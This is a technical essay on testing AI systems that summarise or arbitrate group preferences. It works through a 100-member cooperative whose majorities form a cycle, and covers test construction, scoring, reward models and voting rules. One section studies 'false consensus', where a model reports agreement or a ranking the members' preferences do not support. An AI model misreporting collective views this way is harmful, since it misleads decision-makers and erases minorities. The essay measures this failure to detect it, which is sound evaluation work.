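*Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) sets out the construction in McGarvey's proof, which an evaluator can use to build test cases. To make A beat B, the evaluator adds two voters. One ranks A, then B, then the other options, and the second ranks the other options in reverse order, then A, then B. Both prefer A to B but they disagree about every other pair, so together they add 2 to A's margin over B and nothing to any other margin. The construction gives these voters for the cooperative's three margins.

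| Majority wanted | The two rankings | Copies | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | A, B, C and C, A, B | 15 | 30 |
| B over C | B, C, A and A, B, C | 25 | 50 |
| C over A | C, A, B and B, C, A | 10 | 20 |

The voters are the cooperative's 100 members. Of these, 40 rank the options A, B, C; 35 rank them B, C, A; and 25 rank them C, A, B.

The evaluator knows every voter's preferences in a constructed profile, but the voters may be unlike any real population. A construction that uses two voters for each pair of options needs 90 voters for ten options, and they split 46 to 44 on every pair. Copying every voter the same number of times enlarges the group without changing the percentages.

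The number of voters also limits which majority patterns a test set can contain. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) notes that an even number of voters always produces even margins, while an odd number rules out ties. Three voters can produce every tie-free pattern of majorities on seven options but not every one on eight. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) describes a pattern on 23 options that no five voters can produce. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) adds that three voters can produce some patterns only if they are unanimous about at least one pair. With few voters and many options, it is therefore easier to write the rankings first and then count the majorities.

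### Random profiles with a chosen level of agreement

Random profiles are rarely cyclic. In the simulation Liu and colleagues ran for their work on reward models, about 6 per cent of three-option profiles were cyclic, so an evaluator would have to draw about 16 to find one.

The Mallows model, from 1957, lets the evaluator control how much people agree. It starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. The swap distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. In the form given in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026), the rule is:

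Probability of a ranking ∝ φ^(swap distance from the central ranking)

When φ is 0, everyone holds the central ranking, and when φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely. With the central ranking A, B, C and φ = 0.5, about 38 per cent of people rank the options A, B, C and 5 per cent rank them C, B, A. On average, 67 per cent prefer A to B, 67 per cent prefer B to C and 76 per cent prefer A to C.

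The evaluator knows every ranking drawn, but assumes that opinions scatter around a single ranking. In a large population, the majority then follows that central ranking, so the model mainly produces cases without cycles. The evaluator can get cycles by scattering each of the cooperative's three blocs around its own ranking, but the scatter can also destroy the cycle. At φ = 0.5, C's expected margin over A falls from 20 to about −1. The evaluator therefore has to recount the majorities after every draw.

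The same φ also produces rankings that are relatively closer to the central ranking when there are more options. At φ = 0.5, the average distance from the central ranking is 60 per cent of the average for random rankings when there are three options, and 32 per cent when there are ten. The *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) describes a normalised parameter that sets this percentage directly. *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (2021) found that Mallows profiles can closely resemble real elections if the researcher chooses φ to suit the type of election and the number of candidates, though all its experiments had ten candidates.

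*Map of Elections* (2024) describes a variant that reverses a fixed share of the rankings, which creates two opposed camps. If 40 per cent of people hold reversed rankings, the majority preference in a large population still matches the central ranking. A test set needs such populations to check that an arbiter doesn't mistake a deep division for a cycle.

### Recorded rankings and surveys

PrefLib, a public database of rankings, lets an evaluator use votes from real elections. It includes the American Psychological Association's 2000 presidential election, which had five candidates and 20,239 voters. *Population-Level Generative Modeling for Ranking Data* (2026) kept only the ballots that ranked all five without ties. An evaluator who uses this subset knows how these voters ranked the candidates, but has to assume that they resemble the voters who left candidates out.

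Some researchers fill in the missing places on incomplete ballots at random or by copying the pattern of other ballots, which can create majorities that weren't in the original votes. Boehmer and Schaar avoided this by deleting voters and candidates until every remaining voter had ranked every remaining candidate. The preferences that remain are all ones that voters expressed, but deleting a candidate can remove a cycle that existed in the full election.

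Surveys usually record less than full rankings. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) uses 4,500 human answer distributions for 92 questions, each giving the share of a group that chose each answer. Such shares can't establish a cycle. The cooperative's first choices split 40, 35 and 25. If the 25 members who like the playground best ranked the bicycle store second, the cycle would end but the split would stay the same.

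A survey in which each person rates every option is more useful, because the evaluator can turn the ratings into rankings. The evaluator must still decide how to treat tied ratings and assume that the respondents represent the population. Researchers often weight responses to correct for under-represented groups, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) does with Asian opinion surveys. Weighting can remove a cycle, as it did in the data for Peru's 2011 election, so an evaluator should decide whether to treat the weighted or unweighted count as correct before testing the arbiter.

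### Pairing each cycle with a near-identical ranking

Each cyclic profile needs a matching acyclic profile, because otherwise an arbiter could get a perfect score by always reporting a cycle. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found this problem in a related task, where models had to match two groups of agents so that no two agents would have reason to leave their partners for each other. This is sometimes impossible. Under the strictest version of the condition, with 30 agents, GPT-5.2 correctly identified 97 per cent of the impossible cases but failed to return a valid matching in 93 per cent of the solvable ones.

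To find the cooperative's twin, the evaluator looks for the smallest change that reverses one of the three majorities. Each member who changes sides moves a margin by 2. C's margin of 20 over A is the smallest, so ten changes produce a tie and eleven end the cycle. The evaluator takes the eleven from the 35 members who rank B, C, A and swaps only their last two projects. A still beats B by 65 to 35 and B still beats C by 75 to 25, but A now beats C by 51 to 49, so the majority ranking is A, B, C. The first choices still split 40, 35 and 25.

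| Members who swap C and A | C against A | Majority relation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 to 40 | Cycle |
| 9 | 51 to 49 | Cycle |
| 10 | 50 to 50 | A beats B, B beats C, A and C tie |
| 11 | 49 to 51 | Ranking A, B, C |
| 20 | 40 to 60 | Ranking A, B, C |

The version with eleven swaps is harder than the original profile, because miscounting two members can reverse a majority of 51 to 49 but not one of 60 to 40. A fair comparison would pair the original with the 20-swap version, and the nine-swap version with the eleven-swap version.

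### Scoring the reports

Five scores cover the main ways in which a description of a population can be wrong.

- Pairwise accuracy: pairs for which the arbiter names the true winner, or correctly reports a tie ÷ all pairs.
- Margin error: the average absolute difference between the reported margin and the true one.
- True-cycle rate: cyclic profiles that the arbiter reports as cyclic ÷ all cyclic profiles.
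- False-cycle rate: acyclic profiles that the arbiter reports as cyclic ÷ all acyclic profiles.
- False-ranking rate: cyclic profiles that the arbiter reports as a ranking ÷ all cyclic profiles.

Suppose an arbiter gives these answers for 100 cyclic profiles and their 100 twins.

| Population | Reported a cycle | Reported a ranking | Gave neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | 62 | 30 | 8 | 100 |
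| Acyclic | 9 | 86 | 5 | 100 |

The arbiter's true-cycle rate is 62 per cent, its false-cycle rate 9 per cent and its false-ranking rate 30 per cent. An arbiter that ignored the rankings would report cycles equally often for cyclic and acyclic profiles, so the 53-point gap between the first two rates shows that this one responds to the profile.

The evaluator also has to check whether the 86 rankings are correct. If 80 of them match the majority ranking, the arbiter has described 80 per cent of the acyclic populations correctly. A stricter score counts only the pairs of twins for which both descriptions are correct, so an arbiter that always reports a cycle, or always reports a ranking, scores zero.

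Pairwise accuracy can be high even when an arbiter detects no cycles. An arbiter that always ranks the options A, B, C gets two of the cooperative's three pairs right and all three of its twin's, so its accuracy is 83 per cent although its true-cycle rate is zero.

Margin error measures how far the reported margins are from the true ones. Suppose an arbiter reports the cooperative's majorities as 70 to 30 for A over B, 75 to 25 for B over C and 55 to 45 for C over A. Every winner is correct, but the margins are off by 10, 0 and 10 points, an average of 6.7, and the errors make the insulation look more popular than it is.

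### Rankings, statements or only a name

An evaluator can describe the same population to an arbiter by giving it all the members' rankings to test its arithmetic, their written statements to test its interpretation, or only the population's name to test the information it already has about them.

#### Full rankings

Hosseini and colleagues tested the models' arithmetic directly by asking how many agents preferred one item to another. Each question had as many items as agents, and each model answered 30 questions of each type.

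| Model | Correct, 50 agents | Correct, 100 agents | Average error when wrong, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 40% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 57% | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 13% | 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0% | 0% | 27.7 |

Miscounting three agents changes the margin by 6, which doesn't affect the result of a 65 to 35 vote but can reverse a 51 to 49 one. The cooperative should be easier, because its rankings have 300 entries, compared with 10,000 when 100 agents rank 100 items. Newer models have replaced all four of these models, and letting models write and run code removed the errors caused by longer lists. An arbiter that still fails this condition is not ready for the other two.

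#### Written statements

A test that turns each ranking into a sentence such as "I like the bicycle store most, then the playground" is still mostly a test of arithmetic. A more realistic statement is "Our heating bills are the real problem, and the playground can wait." This puts the insulation above the playground but leaves out the bicycle store. The evaluator should therefore ask several people to work out each member's ranking from the statement alone, and keep only the statements for which they get it right. This still assumes that these readers understood the members correctly.

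Real statements often reveal less than a full ranking, and an arbiter can't recover preferences that the text doesn't contain. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) used data from 42 people who wrote down their opinions on abortion and rated policy statements from 1 to 5. It measured the likelihood a language model assigned to each policy statement, given a person's opinion. Even with the full opinion, this likelihood had a fairly low correlation with the person's rating, though this may be partly due to the measure.

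Tone is another source of error. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* warns that models without an explicit rule for conflicts may favour assertive wording. To test for this, the evaluator can rewrite one bloc's statements more forcefully, check that readers still infer the same rankings from them, and see whether the reported margins move towards that bloc.

If an arbiter names 98 per cent of majorities correctly from rankings and 85 per cent from statements about the same profiles, the 13-point gap is the accuracy it loses by having to interpret the statements.

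#### Only the population's name

In the third condition, the prompt might name only "adults in Mongolia" and the options. The correct answers have to come from a survey, and most research scores the model on how closely its distribution of answers matches the survey's. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) points out that two distributions can have similar shapes but different most likely answers. If 51 per cent of a population prefers A to B, an estimate of 49 per cent is only two points off but makes B the majority choice, while an estimate of 80 per cent is 29 points off but correctly puts A ahead.

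A close match may not show any knowledge of the population. When OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct stated its answers as percentages without being told which country to represent, Mongolia was the second-closest match among 66 countries and regions, because Mongolian respondents' answers were spread almost evenly.

Models can give repeatable but wrong answers in this condition too. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models gave very similar distributions from run to run, but the distributions differed systematically from human security experts' answers.

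*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) distinguishes simulating many individual respondents from asking for the distribution of answers. If each simulated respondent ranked the options, the evaluator would have a full profile to compare with the survey's. Even an accurate distribution of first choices can't reveal a cycle.

### What existing benchmarks could detect

Several recent benchmarks already contain suitable profiles. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) gives a model every ballot, a voting rule and one voter's true ranking. The score depends on whether the model finds a dishonest ballot that gets that voter a better result. So far the researchers have reported only reference scores, not results for language models. One of the benchmark's five rules, Copeland's, gives an option a point for each head-to-head win. In the cooperative,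 each project would get one point and a fixed tie-breaking order would pick the winner, so the correct answer would not show the cycle.

The Habermas Machine study by Tessler and colleagues (2024) may be the best source for written statements. It used an AI system that drafts statements meant to express a group's common ground. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that participants, in groups of four or five, each ranked four of the system's drafts. According to *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), the study had about 200 participants and nine questions, so there could be around 400 small profiles, each with written opinions. But the participants wrote their opinions before they saw the drafts, so those opinions may not reveal how they would rank the drafts.

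*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) has data on which of two policies each participant preferred, but reduces it to a win rate for each policy. Win rates for the cooperative give the Borda order B, A, C, which does not show the cycle.

Other benchmarks assess the model's final output. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) scores travel plans for several people on usefulness and fairness, among other things. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) uses a trained judge model to score summaries of public deliberation, including how well they represent people's opinions. *SimBench* (2025) compares models' predictions with the answers of real groups.

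| Benchmark or data | What it records about preferences | Could it reveal a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Full rankings | Yes, by asking about three pairs |
| Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues | Full ballots | Yes, by counting the ballots |
| Waterschoot and colleagues | Ratings by groups of 2, 4 or 8 | Yes, in groups of 4 or 8 |
| Habermas Machine study | Rankings by groups of 4 or 5 | Yes, by counting the rankings |
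| *Augmented Democracy* | Choices between pairs of policies | Yes, but not from the win rates |
| Du | Ratings by two users | No, because two people can't form a majority cycle |
| *GroupTravelBench* | Preferences of several travellers | Not from its scores |
| *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* | Opinions and summaries | Not from its scores |
| *SimBench* | Group answer distributions | No |
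| *Improving the Distributional Alignment* | Group answer distributions | No |

None of them scores whether a model reports a cycle. Five have data that could reveal one, so an evaluator could test for this without collecting new preferences. The evaluator would still need to count the majorities, add matching profiles without cycles, and ask the model a new question.

### Familiar profiles and thin majorities

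A model may have seen a test case during training, because Condorcet's paradox appears in many textbooks and anyone can download PrefLib's data. It could then recognise the three rotating rankings and answer "cycle" without counting. The twin with eleven swaps tests for this shortcut, because it still has 40 members who rank A > B > C, 24 who rank B > C > A and 25 who rank C > A > B, but its majorities form a ranking. Newly generated profiles with random names and shuffled lists also make recall less useful.

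When a test concerns a named population, remembering facts about it is part of the task. To tell whether a model has broad knowledge of a country or has memorised a survey table, an evaluator needs results first made public after the model's training data ends.

If the 100 members are a sample, a majority of 51 to 49 could easily go the other way in the full membership. The evaluator can check how stable a result is by repeatedly drawing 100 rankings from the list, with replacement, and recounting. The cooperative's cycle appears in about 97 per cent of such draws. After nine members swap C and A, it appears in only about 54 per cent, so an arbiter that failed to report it might still be right about the wider membership. When the correct answers come from a survey, it is safer to score only majorities that hold in nearly all draws.

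### Letting the arbiter report a cycle

The question must allow a correct answer. If the secretary tells a model to rank the projects from best to worst and it complies, its false-ranking rate on cyclic profiles will be 100 per cent, however well it counts. A forced choice can also hide that the model isn't using the preferences. *Augmented Democracy* leaves out results for models without extra training because they always chose the first of the two policies.

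Offering "there is no consistent ranking" as an answer solves this problem but may lead models to choose it too often. Hosseini and colleagues found this when they gave models 150 comparisons among 100 items and asked which of two items ranked higher. When the comparisons didn't settle the question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered that the information was insufficient if the question was open-ended, but always did if "not enough information" was one of the choices. When the comparisons did settle the question, adding that choice cut its accuracy from 100 to 33 per cent.

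An evaluator should therefore use both formats on the same twins and ask about each pair of options separately. If an arbiter gets all three of the cooperative's pairs right but then describes the members' preferences as the ranking A, B, C, it has counted correctly but misreported the result.

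## Reporting a consensus that does not exist

Suppose the model writes, "Members favour the bicycle store, followed by the insulation and the playground," and the secretary copies this into the minutes. Nobody reading the minutes could tell that 65 of the 100 members prefer the insulation (A) to the bicycle store (B), or that the majorities form a cycle.

False consensus occurs when an AI system reports collective agreement, or a clear collective ranking, that the preference profile does not support. The table shows three forms of this.

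| Form | What the model might write | What the rankings show |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed agreement | "Members agree that the bicycle store should come first" | 35 rank it first |
| Claimed ranking | "Members prefer the bicycle store, then the insulation, then the playground" | 65 prefer the insulation to the bicycle store, and 60 prefer the playground to the insulation |
| Omitted minority | "Members would rather have the bicycle store than the playground" | 75 would, but 25 rank the playground first |

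The sentence in the last row would be accurate if it began "Three quarters of members". A summary can also mislead even when every sentence is true. If it discusses heating bills and bicycles at length but never mentions the playground, readers will assume that nobody wants one.

A model that always gives the ranking B, A, C passes every consistency test, yet two of its three pairwise comparisons contradict the majority. The secretary can detect this error only by comparing the model's answers with the members' rankings.

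### How one score per option hides a cycle

A common way to summarise preferences is to fit the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts pairwise results from one score per option. Suppose a developer fits it to the cooperative's 300 pairwise preferences, three from each member. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the share of members who prefer option *i* to option *j*, and *p*ᵢⱼ the share that the scores predict. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the best-fitting scores satisfy this condition for each option *i*:

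Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ = Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

Each option's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. The actual totals are 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10 for B, 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05 for A and 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85 for C. The scores that predict these totals are about 0.13 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.20 for C.

| Pair | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

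Each prediction is about 17 points too low, and the fit predicts the wrong winner in two of the three comparisons. The cycle also cannot be detected from the scores, because a population that split in the predicted shares would receive exactly the same scores, yet its majority ranking would be B, A, C, with no cycle.

More data makes the mistaken ranking look more certain. With 100 members, the gap between B and A is well within the usual margin of error. With 10,000 members in the same proportions, the scores would be the same, but the gap would be about four standard errors if we treat the comparisons as independent. An analyst could report with high statistical confidence that people prefer the bicycle store to the insulation, although 65 per cent prefer the insulation.

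The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If people compare A with B 20% more often than they compare the other pairs, A moves into first place even though nobody has changed their mind.

The scores can also contradict the majority when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, where 60 members rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A, the scores follow the Borda order and put B first, although A is the Condorcet winner. Picking B is still defensible, but someone who reads the scores as a description of what most members prefer will infer a consensus that does not exist.

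### When a linear reward can follow the majority

A reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so it calculates each score from features of the text. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) study the simplest version, a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of the features. They want it to meet two conditions. The first is Pareto optimality, Arrow's condition that the result must respect unanimous preferences. The second is pairwise majority consistency, which requires the majority's choice in every pair to get the higher reward, provided that the majority relation has no cycle. Because the second condition doesn't apply when there is a cycle, a developer could find no violation of it in a reward model that hides the cooperative's cycle.

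A Bradley–Terry fit always respects unanimous preferences when each option has its own free score and every pair is compared equally often. If everybody prefers one option to another, the preferred option does at least as well against every rival and so has more wins in total. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a linear reward can fail even this condition, because the features limit which rankings it can produce. If cost is the only feature, for example, a linear reward can rank the projects only from cheapest to most expensive or the reverse. It could not produce the majority ranking B, C, A that arises when members judge each project by their ideal budgets, because that ranking puts the mid-priced bicycle store first.

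Nasipuri and colleagues give an exact test. Let *x*ₐ be the list of features of option *a*. A linear reward can follow a set of majority preferences unless there are weights μ, none negative and not all zero, for which the differences between winners and losers cancel out:

Σ μₐᵦ (*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ) = 0

The sum runs over every pair in which the majority prefers *a* to *b*. The differences around a cycle cancel whatever the features are, because (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore discard enough majority preferences to break every cycle before they apply the test. Once the cycles are gone, a linear reward with enough features can match the remaining majority preferences. With *d* features, it can produce any ranking of up to *d* + 1 options, provided the options do not line up in some special way. Ranking three projects therefore takes only two features, but a reward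 model usually has to rank far more answers than it has features.

Their own method looks for a linear reward that reverses as few majority preferences as possible. They tested it on participants' rankings from the Habermas Machine study. In samples of 500 groups, a linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed 22.7 per cent of the non-unanimous majority preferences and 2.2 per cent of the unanimous ones. The new method reversed 1.7 and 0.4 per cent. These figures come from the same rankings used for fitting, on which the new method is designed to minimise reversals, so its advantage on new statements could be much smaller.

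### Simulated groups that agree too often

Someone might also estimate agreement by simulating a meeting in which an AI agent stands in for each member. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested whether such meetings end in agreement as often as real ones. The test used 100 recorded online chats in which small groups tackled the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Each agent received one participant's answer from before the discussion, talked to the other agents and then gave a final answer. All the agents ran on the same DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode.

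Of the 45 human groups where every person had posted a message, 51.1 per cent ended with identical final answers. The simulated versions of these groups reached full consensus 85.2 per cent of the time in chat mode and 95.6 per cent in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a comparison based on submitted answers in 98 groups produced almost the same gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points.

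The rate of full consensus among the 100 human groups depends heavily on whether it includes the participants who never posted, about a fifth of the total. It is 24.0 per cent if each of them counts as holding their last recorded answer, and 57.0 per cent if only people who posted count.

Agreement among the agents was a poor sign that they were right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern", groups in reasoning mode still reached full consensus 98.7 per cent of the time, but 74.0 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. On the original puzzle, 91.0 per cent of groups in reasoning mode agreed even when the agents could not see one another's messages, so most of that agreement came from running the same model several times rather than from discussion. In chat mode, however, seeing one another's messages raised the rate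 of full consensus from 31.0 to 87.0 per cent.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports a similar problem in groups of small models, some of which became confident in known falsehoods however the agents were connected. But four of the models tested rejected the false claims.

Shao also found the opposite error on a question with no correct answer. In a replay of a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of AI-assisted hiring, the agents held their assigned opinions more rigidly than the students had, and their views converged less. This result is tentative because it covers only five groups and 20 students, but it suggests that the direction of the error depends on the task.

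These experiments simulated deliberation, not arbitration. The agents played the members, and nobody asked a model to describe a real group's views. Shao's results are a good reason not to record a simulated meeting as the members' opinion, but they don't measure how often a model that has read the members' rankings will invent an agreement.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to have AI write a group's common position is the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it from Chinchilla, a now long-outdated language model, and tested it on more than 5,000 people in the UK. Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One version of the model drafted group statements, and another predicted how each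 participant would rank them. The Schulze method, a voting rule, combined the predicted rankings to select the winning statement.

The system repeated this process to produce several statements, which the participants then ranked. They wrote critiques of the winner, the system drafted revisions, and they voted again. The human vote matters because the system's earlier vote counts only predictions, so a version without the human vote could report support that nobody had given. The Schulze method also picks a winner when majorities over the drafts form a cycle, and the cycle need not appear in the winning text.

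#### Endorsement and minority weight

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with people they had trained to write group statements and paid a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time. Outside raters judged the system's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings of whether the statements included the minority's view did not differ significantly between the two.

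Discussion through the system also changed people's positions. In one set of groups, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Participants who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge on average. Agreement rose similarly in a later online assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population.

To measure minority influence, the researchers turned each text into a list of numbers and located it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then calculated which weights on the majority's and minority's opinions would reproduce the group statement's position. The minority made up 29 per cent of participants on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

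This is good evidence that the statements did not simply adopt the majority's position. It is weaker evidence that they reported the minority's objections, because a vague text that mentions neither side's reasons can also fall between the two positions. The weights are averages, so some statements may have ignored the minority entirely.

#### Later criticism

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the Schulze method lets a slight majority override everyone else. They propose a test called the proportional veto core, which lets a group of members block an option under this condition:

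Share of the alternatives that they all prefer to it > 1 − their share of the members

Suppose the cooperative's three projects are the only alternatives. The 35 members who rank the insulation last can block it, because they all prefer two thirds of the alternatives to it and the threshold for a group their size is 65 per cent. The 40 who rank the playground last can block it too, because their threshold is only 60 per cent. The 25 who rank the bicycle store last can't block it, because their threshold is 75 per cent. The 65 who prefer the insulation to the bicycle store can't block the store either, because they need more than 35 per cent and one project is only a third. This leaves only the bicycle store, whereas the Schulze method picks the insulation.

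The veto test protects sizeable minorities from the options they like least, but passing it does not mean that people agree. Sixty-five members would still rather have the insulation. Chooi and colleagues also used preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people, and found that the Schulze method could select statements that did badly on their test. Those results do not show how often the method failed the participants in the original study.

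Other critics question whether consensus should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Jürgen Habermas, after whom the system is named, did not make consensus the aim of discussion. The paper concludes that endorsement is not enough, and that participants must be able to trace and contest how a system represents their contributions.

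### Minority views in AI summaries

A summary of a public consultation may cover thousands of comments, so few readers can check what it leaves out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* examined this problem with 18 models and 1,000 written opinions on each of two topics, US tariffs and how AI changes people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. A trained judge model then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

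Every model represented the self-described minority less well. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, equal to about 0.6 and 0.2 points on the five-point scale that people used to rate summaries for training the judge. A different method, which used software to find unusual opinions, gave average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. When the researchers split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap almost disappeared, so the size of the minority does not explain it.

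The judge's scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48. The judge may also underrate how well a summary covers an opinion expressed in unusual words, which would exaggerate the gap. The participants were recruited to answer a survey, and people who respond to a real consultation may write longer or more organised comments. The evidence for some neglect of minorities is fairly strong, but the extent of that neglect in practice is uncertain.

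An evaluator also needs to decide whether to look for people who feel outnumbered or people whose arguments are unusual. Fewer than 10 per cent of the people in either group were in both. Many who felt outnumbered had written fairly typical opinions, and many with unusual arguments did not see themselves as a minority.

### Checking each claim with the members

The secretary can test a summary for false consensus by turning each claim of agreement into a proposition and asking the members whether they support it.

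1. She lists each sentence that attributes a view to the group, including indirect ones such as "there is broad support for cycling facilities". A second person does the same, because readers may disagree about what counts as a claim.
2. She decides how much support each wording requires before she sees any results. For example, "members agree" might require 90 per cent and "most members" more than half.
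3. She adds views from the members' original comments that the summary left out. Otherwise the test can't detect omissions.
4. The members rate each proposition privately as "support", "oppose" or "no opinion", without seeing what the summary claimed.
5. She compares the claimed support with the actual support, both overall and within each subgroup.

Privacy matters because people may go along with a majority in public. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) review evidence of this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They also tested a remedy in which an AI system paraphrased the junior member's objections and posted them as its own. The junior members participated more but felt less safe, so passing dissent through an AI system is no substitute for a private rating.

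The table applies the test to three claims about the cooperative. Here the rankings already show what the members would answer.

| Claim | 40 members (A, B, C) | 35 members (B, C, A) | 25 members (C, A, B) | All | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Members agree that the bicycle store should come before the playground" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 90% |
| "Most members prefer the bicycle store to the insulation" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 35% | Over 50% |
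| "Most members prefer the playground to the insulation" | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60% | Over 50% |

Two scores summarise the results.

False-consensus rate = claims with less support than their wording requires ÷ all claims of agreement

Omission rate = views held by at least a set share of members that the summary leaves out ÷ all such views

The false-consensus rate here is two thirds. The claim about the playground and the insulation is accurate, but the subgroup columns show that all 40 members of the largest bloc oppose it. A summary that included this claim without mentioning those members would still be flawed.

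A model could get a false-consensus rate of zero by writing "views differ" about everything. The secretary should therefore include some propositions that nearly everyone supports and count how many of these agreements the summary misses. She should also report silent members separately instead of counting them as supporters, since Shao's human consensus rate more than doubled when the scoring rule changed.

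When the raters are only a sample of the population, results for subgroups with few raters are imprecise. With 25 raters from a large subgroup, an observed 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 points. The raters should also come from the people whose comments the model summarised. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the people who rated the summaries had not contributed to them. Their ratings therefore show whether a summary represents people like them, not whether it reports the contributors' views accurately.

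### When the statement is a compromise

One could object that a compromise isn't meant to report what people wanted beforehand. If the model proposes building the bicycle store now and insulating the roof next year, it doesn't matter that no member had suggested this. Members may also change their minds after hearing each other's reasons, so comparing the statement with their original rankings would penalise successful mediation.

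This is right about proposals, so the secretary should measure how many members accept a proposal after reading it. But members can accept a text without holding the view it expresses. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a group statement because they consider the process fair, even if they still disagree with parts of it. They call this "settled disagreement". The secretary can distinguish acceptance from agreement by asking each member, "Do you accept this as the group's statement?" and "Is this your own view?"

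The statement has to match what she measured. If 80 members accept the compromise, "Eighty members accept this plan" is accurate. "Members have always wanted the bicycle store first" would still be false, because 65 of them preferred the insulation when they ranked the projects.

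## Choosing an action when the majority is cyclic

The secretary now has an accurate report of the cycle, but she still has to spend the money. The report shows that 65 members prefer the insulation (A) to the bicycle store (B), 75 prefer B to the playground (C), and 60 prefer C to A.

An arbiter can describe this cycle accurately and still choose a project. It could write: "No project beats both of the others. The rule you adopted in March overrides the smallest majority, so it selects the insulation. Sixty members prefer the playground to the insulation." An evaluator can check the description against the rankings and the choice against the rule. The arbiter would misreport the members' preferences only if it also called the insulation what the majority wants.

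The cooperative has to adopt the rule before anyone sees the rankings, because each project wins under some order of votes. An arbiter that picks its rule afterwards can therefore pick the winner.

### Four rules applied to the cooperative

Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle. It keeps B over C (margin 50) and A over B (30), then drops C over A (20). The result is the ranking A, B, C.

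The Schulze method also compares projects through chains of majorities. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) defines a chain's strength as that of its weakest link. No majority prefers B to A, but B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 20, so the chain from B to A through C has a strength of 20. One project ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back.

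| Pair | Strongest chain | Strongest chain back | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A to B: 30 | B to C to A: 20 | A |
| A and C | A to B to C: 30 | C to A: 20 | A |
| B and C | B to C: 50 | C to A to B: 20 | B |

Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that matches the most pairwise preferences. Each member has three, for a total of 300. The ranking A, B, C matches 65 + 75 + 40 = 180 of them. The ranking B, C, A matches 170, and no other ranking matches more than 150.

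The Borda count picks B, whose margins add up to 20, against 10 for A and −30 for C.

Three of the four rules choose A, but they are not independent evidence for it. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) shows that with three options, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny always pick the same winner as maximin, which chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Here that is A, whose worst defeat is by 20, compared with 30 for B and 50 for C. Condorcet proposed this solution for three options in 1785. With four or more options, the rules can disagree.

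#### What each rule discards

The rules that pick A override the 60 members who prefer the playground to the insulation. With three options, these rules also depend only on the order of the margins, not on how much they differ. If the blocs had 34, 33 and 33 members, the majorities would be 67, 67 and 66, and the rules would override the majority of 66 because it was one vote smaller than the others.

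The Borda count chooses the bicycle store (B), although 65 members prefer the insulation (A). B comes first because of its large margin over C, which finishes last. Nanson's rule, which Brandt and colleagues also discuss, uses the same scores but removes every project whose total is not positive and then counts again. This removes C, and A then beats B by 30.

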